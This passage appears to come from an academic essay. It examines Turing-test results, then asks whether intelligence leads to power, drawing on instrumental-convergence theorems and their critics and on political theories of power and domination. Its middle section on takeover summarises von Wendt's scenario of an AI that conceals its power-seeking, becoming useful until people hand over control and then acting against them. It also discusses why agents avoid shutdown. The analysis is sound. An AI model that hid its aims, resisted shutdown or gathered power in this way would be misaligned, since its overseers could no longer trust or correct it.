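The sample is small, though. Judges who could spot the human 60 per cent of the time on average would still do this badly in about one experiment in five. The result makes it unlikely that Finnish judges can easily identify the model, but they could still do modestly better than guessing.

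### Longer conversations

Five minutes is a short time to decide whether someone is human, especially if half of it is small talk, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with conversations that lasted exactly fifteen minutes. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona.

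Questioners picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. GPT-5's result was only just significantly above chance, but tripling the time did not let people catch either language model. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but most judges asked only about five questions, so the games were a weaker test than their length suggests.

Jones and Bergen accept that a test of an hour or more might be harder to pass. But extra time helps only if interrogators know how to use it, and fifteen minutes of small talk may reveal little more than five.

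### Better judges

The questioners were also amateurs. Neither their self-reported knowledge of language models nor how often they used chatbots predicted how well they did. This is some evidence that expertise wouldn't have helped, but people who say they know a lot about AI are different from people whose job is to detect machines. Jones and Bergen didn't test experts, pay people for correct answers or let them practise with feedback, but they suggest doing so in future.

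Hager, Rathi and colleagues, including Jones, later tested programs on transcripts from the five-minute games in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026). For each of 557 pairs of conversations, the programs had to pick the one between two humans. The original questioners had been right in 55 per cent of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right in 89 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 78 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 76 per cent.

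The persona made the language models less accurate judges too. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96 per cent of the time when the hidden model had no persona and 59 per cent when it had one. Human questioners were right 69 and 40 per cent of the time, respectively. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, but it was right only 59 per cent of the time about ELIZA, which both language models identified every time. GPTZero is therefore better described as a detector of language models than of machines in general.

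These judges had an unfair advantage because they were newer than the models they were judging and may have seen those models' writing during training. They were also at a disadvantage because they had to work from questions somebody else had asked. Even so, GPTZero's success shows that the text of GPT-4.5's conversations differed from a person's in a way that the questioners missed or misread.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a machine can pass. Its writing may have no detectable difference from human writing, so that no judge could do better than chance, or there may be a detectable difference that the judge fails to use. An ordinary Turing test gives the same score in both cases.

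Researchers showed 3,824 people a short story about a social situation, such as a lie or a misunderstanding, and two correct answers to a question about it, one from a person and the other from GPT-4 or GPT-5. Each participant judged one pair and had to pick out either the human answer or the AI one. Nobody had told the models to imitate people, so the participants' task was easier than in the full imitation game.

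People became worse at telling human answers from AI answers as the models improved. On a sensitivity scale where 0 means guessing, they scored 1.10 at finding the human answer when the other came from GPT-4, and 0.27 when it came from GPT-5. They did somewhat better at finding the AI answer, scoring 1.36 with GPT-4 and 0.77 with GPT-5. GPT-5, judging its own answers against human ones, scored about 2 on both tasks.

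The differences had shrunk, but not nearly enough to explain this. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation could still identify the source of an answer about 93 per cent of the time for GPT-5, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-4. Part of the explanation is that people still treated long answers as a sign of AI, although GPT-5, unlike GPT-4, didn't write longer answers than people did. Participants who used chatbots more often were better at identifying GPT-5's answers and paid more attention to typos and punctuation, which suggests that experience can help after all.

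AI judges are not always better than people. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time, then asked all of them, models included, who the humans were. People were 72 per cent accurate and the models 47 per cent. An answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and no machine, so guessing would be right one time in eight.

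The models in these rooms were small enough for anyone to download, and they were not hard to spot. People's messages averaged about five words, and the models' were more than three times as long. People also made roughly twice as many spelling mistakes. Thirteen of the 17 people also had a background in computing. The experiment shows that not all language models pass, but it doesn't count against the results for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

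Speech is also harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, people were right 73 per cent of the time and the best of nine AI judges 63 per cent. Turing had kept voices out of his game so that it would not test how a machine sounds.

Another kind of expert is someone who knows the person being imitated. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to impersonate one of the authors, using ten years of that author's messages, and asked friends and colleagues to judge. The judges chose the system over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and the rules kept the conversation to a set topic, so judges could not ask, for example, what they had received for their last birthday. The experiment shows what a harder version of the game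 could look like, but it does not show that a machine can fool someone's friends.

Jones and Bergen can still reasonably say that the models passed. Turing wanted an average questioner and kept experts on machines off his jury, so a good detector's success doesn't overturn the verdict of ordinary people. But the result depended as much on who was asking the questions, and when, as on the models. People who learn what to look for might do better next year.

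### Passing by another route

GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games with one set of instructions and 73 per cent with another, which is the strongest evidence that the test now measures something other than intelligence. Whatever intelligence the model has was the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference must have come from something else.

Jones and Bergen argue that the models did not pass by superficial tricks, because a program in the three-party game has to beat a real person, and slang and typos alone could not be enough for that. ELIZA could not have played the part, however good its instructions. But if questioners rely on style, a program that exaggerates the style they look for can beat a person who is not thinking about it.

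General ability probably still matters. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* tested this in a different way.

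## Does intelligence bring power?

Turing expected that machines able to outthink people would eventually take control, but he did not explain why the one should lead to the other. If it does, a separate test for control may be unnecessary, because a good intelligence test would already pick out the machines capable of it. The usual argument has three steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments.
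2. Power helps with almost any goal.
3. Therefore a very intelligent system will gain power, or at least try to.

The conclusion that intelligence brings power is ambiguous. It could mean that intelligence makes a system able to gain power, likely to gain it, or inclined to want it. A brilliant mathematician could probably learn to count cards, but she is unlikely to bankrupt a casino and may not want to gamble.

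### Intelligence as achieving goals

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) gave the first premise its best-known form in *Universal Intelligence*. From what experts' definitions of human intelligence had in common, they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program.

In their model, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a higher number when the agent is doing better. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a few rounds and changes its guess.

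Legg and Hutter then turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
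- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π) is the sum of the weighted rewards over all the environments, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and the other of 6 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one would score 0.1, while one that earned 0.2 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one would score only about 0.04. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly but did nothing else, gets a very low score for the same reason.

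Legg and Hutter need weights because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. They give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but no examiner would accept that answer.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight. The choice of weights matters a good deal for the question of power. A realistic society, with thousands of people who all have their own plans, would presumably take a very long program to describe, so it would get almost no weight. An agent could therefore get an excellent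 score and still be very bad at office politics.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter say they are offering a definition, not a practical test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to get closer to a practical test, and accepted that building one was not straightforward. Any real test could only try the agent in a sample of environments, and someone would have to decide whether those environments included other people.

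### Stalin and the physicists

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that equating intelligence with dominance was "the main fallacy of the whole debate about AI existential risk". (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.) He said that the smartest people are not the ones who dominate others or most want to. He attributed the desire to dominate to evolution. In his view, humans, chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have it because they live in social hierarchies, while orangutans are clever but lack it because they are not social. Politicians and business leaders often employ people smarter than themselves, and most of those people don't want to take over. LeCun expected engineers to design AI systems that were likewise smarter than people but had no desire to dominate them.

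The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, reached a similar view by questioning his own definition of intelligence. He had defined it as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone asked him whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that the definition would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He could have redefined intelligence as skill with abstract ideas, but he writes that physicists "are not running the world", and the most powerful people don't have the most of that skill either.

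Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government that gives him his authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because their designers reward strategic reasoning and leave out most of what matters in politics. He also says that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty himself, but that having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

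Developers currently make AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel doubts that skill at these tasks has much to do with power. He accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he expects automated companies to beat everyone else through ordinary commercial competition, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

Legg and Hutter have a good answer to the example of Stalin. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has learned to say yes every time, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. That player does better without being more intelligent, because intelligence means choosing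 what is most likely to work given what you know. Similarly, Stalin succeeded in one environment, with the help of a party, a secret police and a lot of luck, and nobody knows how he would have done in a very different one.

This answer defeats the argument it was meant to save. If Stalin's police count as part of his ability to achieve goals, then he was a genius by this definition. If they don't, then intelligence doesn't include power, and a test of one can't serve as a test of the other. A defender would have to argue instead that intelligence leads to power, which needs separate evidence.

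Clever people rarely rule, but this is only weak evidence against the claim that intelligence brings power. People who compete for power are fairly similar in intelligence, at least compared with the gap between a person and a chimpanzee. In the same way, height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, but nobody four feet tall plays at that level. The weak link between intelligence and power among people would therefore tell us little about a machine far more intelligent than any person.

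### Dominance as a means

Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who writes about AI risk, replied to LeCun that an AI could seek control without any drive to dominate if its goal conflicted with someone else's. He describes what he calls a game of dominance, which begins whenever two agents have different goals, has no rules, and is won by whoever gets closest to achieving their goal. An AI could want to be in charge merely to keep others from blocking its goal, without the enjoyment of being in charge that evolution may have given baboons.

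Von Wendt accepts that intelligence alone doesn't win this game. Money, connections, trust, ruthlessness and even good looks also help. But he thinks AI systems have other advantages, such as speed, memory and the ability to copy themselves. He also suggests that an AI's easiest strategy would be to hide that it was playing. It could make itself useful until people willingly handed over decisions and resources, and only later act against them. Von Wendt also notes that dictators often start in the position of LeCun's contented staff member. Stalin rose through the post of general secretary, which many of his colleagues regarded as dull administrative work.

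This is also a good reply to Patel, because it accepts that power depends on trust and explains how a machine might gain that trust. However, von Wendt is too quick to assume that different goals lead to a fight. Two people who want different things for dinner can compromise, take turns or eat separately without either dominating the other. His argument is strongest when the goals are incompatible and the AI cares enough about its own to risk a conflict. LeCun assumes that engineers will prevent this situation, while von Wendt says that nobody knows how to.

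A reader commenting on Patel's essay used his point about groups to argue against him. A human group has to combine the talents of different people, such as a physicist who understands energy and a politician who understands voters. A single AI could have both kinds of knowledge and run as thousands of nearly identical copies, all working towards the same goals. If Britain gained more from its many Trevithicks than any one of them gained for himself, the copies as a group might likewise gain more than any single copy.

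Copying an AI system does not make people trust it with more. If a clerk isn't allowed to sign cheques, a thousand copies of the clerk wouldn't be allowed to either. The copies might find another way to get the money, or one of them might persuade someone who can sign. They might also fail to cooperate if their users had given them different jobs. Copying helps explain how an AI could gain power without strength of its own, but how likely this is depends on what people allow the copies to do.

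### Measuring power as options

Von Wendt's idea that dominance is a means to other goals is a version of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same means useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea in 2012. The standard example is staying in existence. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out, a robot can't fetch coffee if it has been destroyed.

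Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove something of this kind mathematically. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that move the agent between them. Each state has a reward, and a complete list of the rewards, called a reward function, represents the agent's goal. They then define POWER, written in capitals, as how well an agent in a given state could do on average over many possible goals:

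POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over R of [V\*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here, s is the agent's current state and R is one possible reward function. V\*<sub>R</sub> is the total reward that the agent would collect starting from s if it made the best possible choices. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent's choices can't change it. Multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

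A robot with three possible states shows how this works. It can be in the kitchen, in the garden or off. While it is on, it can stay where it is, move to the other place or switch itself off. Once off, it stays off. Nobody knows what the robot's goal will be, so each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1.

When the robot is off, it has one possible future, and the average of one random number is 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. When it is in the kitchen, it can go to whichever of the three states has the highest reward and stay there. The average of the highest of three random numbers is 3/4, so its POWER is 3/4. The same is true in the garden.

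The robot doesn't always prefer the states with more POWER. Suppose the three rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to assign them:

| Kitchen | Garden | Off | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Kitchen |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Kitchen |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Garden |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Garden |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Off |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Off |

The robot should stay on in four cases and switch itself off in two. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the possible goals. They prove that if one state offers all the options of another, and possibly more, it wins or ties the vote on which has more POWER. The options don't have to be the same, as long as relabeling the states makes them match. Under some further conditions, the action that keeps more options open also wins or ties the vote on which action is best.

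Another of their theorems covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward. For most reward functions, these agents avoid ending up in any given final state. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies is stuck on the "game over" screen, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. Agents therefore do better by staying alive under most reward functions, even ones that are nothing like the game's usual score.

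POWER is not always worth pursuing. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is best for only a third of the possible goals, even though it leads to more POWER. This is why the theorems include conditions on how the options compare.

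POWER also differs from power over people. The robot has more POWER in the kitchen than when it is off, even if it lives alone. It can seek POWER while doing what its owner wants, for instance by charging its battery. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others. They conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Their proofs cover only agents that choose perfectly in a world with finitely many states, which no real system does.

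### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that these theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems will try to disempower humanity. He separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent is likely to pursue power, and, the strongest, that it is likely to pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

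Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues prove something about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, then suggest with little argument that this leads to taking resources from others. Wanting to avoid shutdown is very different from wanting to rule. He adds that having more POWER just means being better placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it.

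His cleverest objection concerns how states are counted in the theorems. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If the robot can directly enter any of three dream states instead of "off", it has five possible states, and the highest reward is in Dreamland for 60 per cent of random goals. With ten dream states, this rises to 83 per cent. By the same kind of reasoning that led Turner and colleagues to expect agents to avoid shutdown, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland.

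Turner and colleagues could accept this result, but then there is an easy way to make the agents harmless. Or they could say that a sensible agent would see that the dream states are all much the same and ignore how many there are. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would want. A better defence is that developers build AI systems to do things in the outside world, such as selling shoes, which an agent can't do by counting sheep. This seems right, but the argument then depends on the goals that developers actually choose, and no longer on a count of all possible goals.

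Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearranged versions of them. The robot in the last row of the table switches itself off, even though the goals in four other rows would have kept it on. He compares this with a man deciding whether to help an old lady across the road. The man could also rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling his values would favour one of these crimes. Nobody concludes that he is likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not give him his values at random.

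In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) had already complained that such arguments ignore the people who design AI systems. He also thought it odd to imagine an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. In the later paper, he tells GPT-4o to suppose that it is a superintelligent computer whose only aim is to cure cancer quickly, and asks whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refuses and gives sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do while working alone on a long task.

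Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledged that some reward functions are more likely than others and that designers usually try to choose good ones, but replied that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage bad behaviour. That may well be true, though the theorems don't show it. It is a claim about how hard it is to train AI systems, and Thorstad is right that it needs its own evidence.

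### When options can be ranked

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that the existing theorems are too narrow but thinks there is some truth in the idea behind them. He assumes that an agent always chooses what it expects to be best by its own standards and that it isn't indifferent to everything, but he assumes nothing else about those standards. He counts one position as more powerful than another if the first lets the agent do everything the second does and something more.

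Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position improves its chances in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even run a small risk to get it. The result covers survival, because an agent that survives can usually still do nothing, and so rarely loses any options. It also covers free information, which removes no options because the agent can always ignore it.

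In real life, though, most choices make some options available and rule out others. Someone who goes into politics gains influence over laws but may have to give up a business. Neither career includes everything the other offers, so Tarsney's theorems don't predict which one a person with unknown goals will choose. He concludes that they may have limited use for prediction, except when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it liked, so it would have nothing to trade off. The theory is therefore most informative about the situation people worry about most, which is also the furthest from anything a tester could safely set up.

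Even then, the agent has to be the kind Tarsney assumes. An agent's goals could include leaving people in charge, in which case some ways of gaining power would defeat that goal. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, because it isn't clear how hard it will be to train dangerous tendencies out of AI systems.

The arguments support the claim that intelligence makes power possible, provided that the system can act on the world or on people, but they do not show that it makes power likely. To judge how likely it is, we would need to know what the system could access, who trusted it and whether its opponents had equally good systems. Patel is right that these factors depend on institutions at least as much as on the machine.

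The claim that intelligence makes a system want power has only partial support. Many goals give an agent some reason to want more options, but that reason can be weak or outweighed by others. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a version of instrumental convergence, concedes that knowing the direction of a pull but not its strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction". For example, cashiers have an incentive to steal from the till every day, but most never do. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems act on such incentives.

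An intelligence test would therefore be a poor substitute for a test of control. A mediocre system that already approved every loan in the country could score lower than a brilliant one that had no access to anything and did not seek any.

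## What power, social control and domination mean

A system that decides every loan application in a country has power, and it may be of several kinds. The system can change what borrowers do and discourage people from ever applying. It may also be able to ruin someone it has always treated well. Political theorists have different accounts of power for these situations, so a test based on one account can easily miss power that falls under another.

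Sociologists use "social control" to mean the ways a society enforces its norms, from gossip to prison. A test of a machine's social control would instead look for dependable power over people. A mayor whose instructions a town follows week after week has social control in this sense. A hoaxer who empties a cinema by shouting "Fire!" does not, because the hoaxer's power over the audience lasts only a minute or two.

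### Dahl's measure

The American political scientist Robert Dahl tried to turn the everyday idea of power into a number. Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They would all do so, but anyone who took this as proof of power over drivers would seem mad. A policeman who makes traffic turn off a road where most of it normally goes straight on does have power over the drivers. In Dahl's view, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. He wrote the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

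M = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

The letter M comes from *Macht*, the German word for power. Suppose a campaigner is collecting signatures for a petition. A resident has a 40 per cent chance of signing if the campaigner phones and a 25 per cent chance if she doesn't. M, her power over the resident's signature, is 0.40 − 0.25, or 0.15. Dahl's own example is a student who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. When his professor threatens to fail him if he doesn't read it, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98.

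M is 0 when A's action makes no difference, and 1 when A can always get B to do something that B would otherwise never do. It can also be negative. Dahl gives the example of a father who asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and whose request makes the son go swimming instead. Power in this sense doesn't depend on what A intends, but A has to act first. A company president may seem to run the firm because everyone follows his announcements, but if the head of sales proposed all of them, the head of sales acted first.

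The campaigner's 0.15 would be the same whether she phoned ten people or ten million, whether the petition called for a park bench or a war, and whether she spent an afternoon or her life savings on the calls. Dahl knew that he could not combine the number of people, the range of their actions and the change in probability into one scale. He could almost always get ten students to turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought the question of who had more power had no answer. It also matters who the people are, since persuading 49 senators to support a law is different from persuading 49 undergraduates.

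A single score for social control would therefore need a rule for weighing small effects on many people against large effects on a few. Dahl left researchers to make such choices according to the purpose of their study.

Dahl also had trouble measuring power in practice. With two colleagues, he ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. Nobody had recorded what each senator did before a vote, so the researchers treated his own vote as a sign of which side he had worked for. They compared how likely the Senate was to pass a measure when he was for it and when he was against it. Dahl saw that a "chameleon" who always guessed which way the majority would go, and voted with it, would rank highest without influencing anyone.

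The same mistake is easy to make with any system that predicts people well. If customers buy 95 per cent of what a shopping assistant recommends, but would have bought the same things without it, M is 0. To find this out, someone has to observe what customers buy when they get no recommendations.

### Threats, reasons and trust

M is the same whether B acts out of fear, respect or agreement. Two other American political scientists, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, thought these differences too important to ignore. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, say that A has power over B only when three things are true:

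- A and B disagree about what matters or what to do.
- B does what A wants.
- B does it for fear of losing something that B values more than whatever disobedience would bring.

Their main example is a sentry who tells an approaching man in uniform to halt or be shot. If the man halts because he is afraid of the gun, the sentry has exercised power. If he halts because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he is responding to authority, and the gun is irrelevant. If he charges the gate and the sentry kills him, the sentry has used force, and his power has failed. They also imagine a man who ignores the order because he wants to die. They think this man is the one with power, because the sentry faces punishment for not shooting.

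Bachrach and Baratz use "influence" for cases where A gets B to change course without making a serious threat. In manipulation, A hides the source and nature of the demand, so B doesn't know that a demand is being made. They class manipulation with force because B has no real choice in either. Their view is close to the more common idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning.

A blackmailer and a good doctor could have the same M over someone. Most people would want a test for dangerous control to tell them apart, so it would have to establish why people comply as well as how often. Bachrach and Baratz admit this looks like mind-reading, but point out that courts infer people's intentions from their behaviour all the time.

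### Issues that never come up

Bachrach and Baratz are better known for another complaint, that researchers look for power only where people make decisions. In a study of New Haven, Dahl had asked whose preferences won on urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations. Different groups won on different issues, and he concluded that no single elite ran the city. But a group that could keep awkward issues from coming to a decision would not show up in a list of winners and losers.

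They call this nondecision-making, the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. One of their examples is a small town that two sociologists studied under the name Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet in a town with strong rural values, few professionals among its leaders and a tradition of settling everything unanimously. Nobody outvoted them, so there was no defeat to record.

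An investigator can't see a nondecision, but can find the grievance behind it by asking the people who have it. It is harder to say who caused the silence. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) fairly objects that the concept fails to separate covert control from a general bias in the way a place works. If the leaders of Springdale had secretly warned the administrators off, an investigator could in principle discover it. But if everyone simply knew how things were done, there may have been no one who caused the silence.

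Dahl's formula can cover this kind of power because it doesn't require a vote or an open quarrel. A researcher could let x be "the administrators raise their grievance" and compare its probability with and without an action by the leaders. The weakness lay in what researchers chose to observe. But a researcher has to think of the missing grievance before measuring anything, and people who design a test may share the assumptions that keep the grievance from coming up.

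### Shaping what people want

The British political theorist Steven Lukes argues in *Power* (2005), the second edition of a 1974 book, that people may have no grievance because someone has shaped what they believe and want. He calls winning open disputes the first dimension of power, controlling the agenda the second and shaping people's wants the third. The third can work through upbringing, the mass media and control of information, and doesn't require brainwashing. He thinks that power is "at its most effective when least observable".

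People whose wants someone else has shaped can look exactly like people who are content. Lukes says that the power to shape wants in this way works against people's real interests, and that claims about those interests can be supported or refuted by evidence. One possible kind of evidence is what people choose when the pressure lifts. If many members of a sect leave as soon as they can read outside newspapers, their earlier contentment looks less genuine. If they read the newspapers and stay, it looks more genuine, although by then they may have other reasons for staying.

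Silence can also have much simpler causes. Lukes borrows a list of them from the sociologist Charles Tilly. People may be resisting in secret, getting something in return, or too poor to rebel. They may also not know where their interests lie, but a researcher who jumps to this explanation risks treating everyone who disagrees as a dupe.

Lukes accepts that any judgement about power involves values. He calls power an "essentially contested concept", meaning that reasonable people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about who has power, because they differ morally and politically. Two testers could therefore record identical answers from the same group and give the system different scores.

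He later decided that his original definition was too narrow, because it covered only power that someone uses against another person's interests. In the second edition he prefers to define power as the ability to bring about significant effects by furthering one's own interests or affecting other people's, for better or worse. Under this definition, a devoted teacher has a good deal of power.

### Ability, use and resources

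Calling power an ability helps to avoid two mistakes that Peter Morriss, a political theorist whose work Lukes draws on, warns about in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*. One is to confuse an ability with its use. A judge still has the power to send people to prison when the court is closed. The other is to confuse an ability with the resources behind it, such as money or weapons.

Bachrach and Baratz suspected that the United States mistook resources for power in the Chinese civil war. The United States gave Chiang Kai-shek's government many weapons but misread what most Chinese people wanted, and he lost. Similarly, a sentry with a gun has no power over an intruder who is too deaf to hear the order. Counting a machine's bank accounts, passwords and computers would measure the resources it could draw on, but not whether it could get people to comply.

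M can describe an unused ability, because it concerns what B would do if A acted. But each value of M covers only one action and one response, while an ability, as Lukes explains, consists of many facts about what would happen in different circumstances. If the campaigner's phone call has an M of 0.15, for example, we still know little about what she could do if she bought the local newspaper.

M can also be 0 because someone is extremely powerful. Suppose a manager dislikes meetings on Fridays and the staff know it, so nobody arranges any. If she orders them not to meet on Fridays, nothing changes, and M is 0. Comparing a day with the order to a day without it misses her power because the staff were already following her wishes. It would be better to compare her office with one that had a different manager, but that is much harder to arrange.

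Bachrach and Baratz describe the opposite error. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept will see all of them pass. He may look powerful even though he is doing what Congress wants.

Morriss also asked why people need the concept of power, and his answer bears on what a test should look for. Sometimes the reason is practical. A spy agency, for example, wants to know who is worth bribing, whether or not that person deserves the job. Sometimes people want to assign responsibility, and someone who couldn't have prevented a disaster has a good excuse. People may also want to judge a whole society, either by whether its citizens can meet their own needs or by whether they are at someone else's mercy. These judgments can differ, since a farmer in a drought may be powerless without being at anyone's mercy, and a slave may have plenty to eat but still be at the owner's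 mercy.

Lukes thinks Morriss separates powerlessness from domination too sharply. In a large city, people may be unable to find a decent home because of the uncoordinated choices of thousands of buyers, lenders and planners. Lukes still counts politicians as powerful, and holds them responsible, if they could fix the problem but don't. His view makes it harder for powerful people to excuse themselves by blaming "the system", though it applies only if somebody could have acted differently.

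### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit made unused power central to his account of domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference includes force, threats, deception and manipulation. The standard illustration is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never interfere, but he could start at any time, so the slave has good reason to flatter him and watch his moods.

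Interference doesn't always involve domination. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The sailors interfered with him when they ignored his pleas to let him go, but they were following his own instructions. In later work, Pettit called interference "uncontrolled" when the person subjected to it does not control it.

Another political theorist, Frank Lovett, gives an account that is easier to turn into a checklist. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), he makes domination depend on three things, all of which come in degrees:

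- how much it would cost the weaker party to leave the relationship
- how much more power the stronger party has
- how far effective rules, known to everyone concerned, limit what the stronger party can do

A worker in a town with a single employer does poorly on the first two. A second employer would make it easier to leave, and an enforceable contract would limit what the boss could do to workers who stayed.

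Pettit and Lovett can disagree about how much rules reduce domination. Suppose a bank's program refuses loans according to a published formula that nobody can appeal against or change. Lovett would see less domination in this than in a manager refusing people on a whim, because the program follows the rules exactly. For Pettit, even a predictable program could dominate the borrowers if they had no control over the formula.

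The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer doubt that unused power needs a separate concept. They argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a slave whose master is almost certain never to interfere is freer than Pettit allows. Probability does matter, and a slave would rather have a kindly master than a cruel one. But the slave's safety still depends on the master's character, which the slave doesn't control and may not know well. A low risk of interference also doesn't explain why the slave should have to flatter the master.

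John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, uses the similar word "dominance" for something quite different. In *Three Notions of "Power"*, he illustrates three kinds of power with three people. Zhu Di, a fifteenth-century emperor of China, had dominance over a vast hierarchy, yet he often gave foreign envoys gifts worth more than those they brought him. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had bargaining power after Facebook paid $1 billion for the company, although it had only 13 employees for him to command. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, could get what he wanted. In 1774, he protected his family from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox. Louis XV, despite his wealth and authority, died of smallpox the same year.

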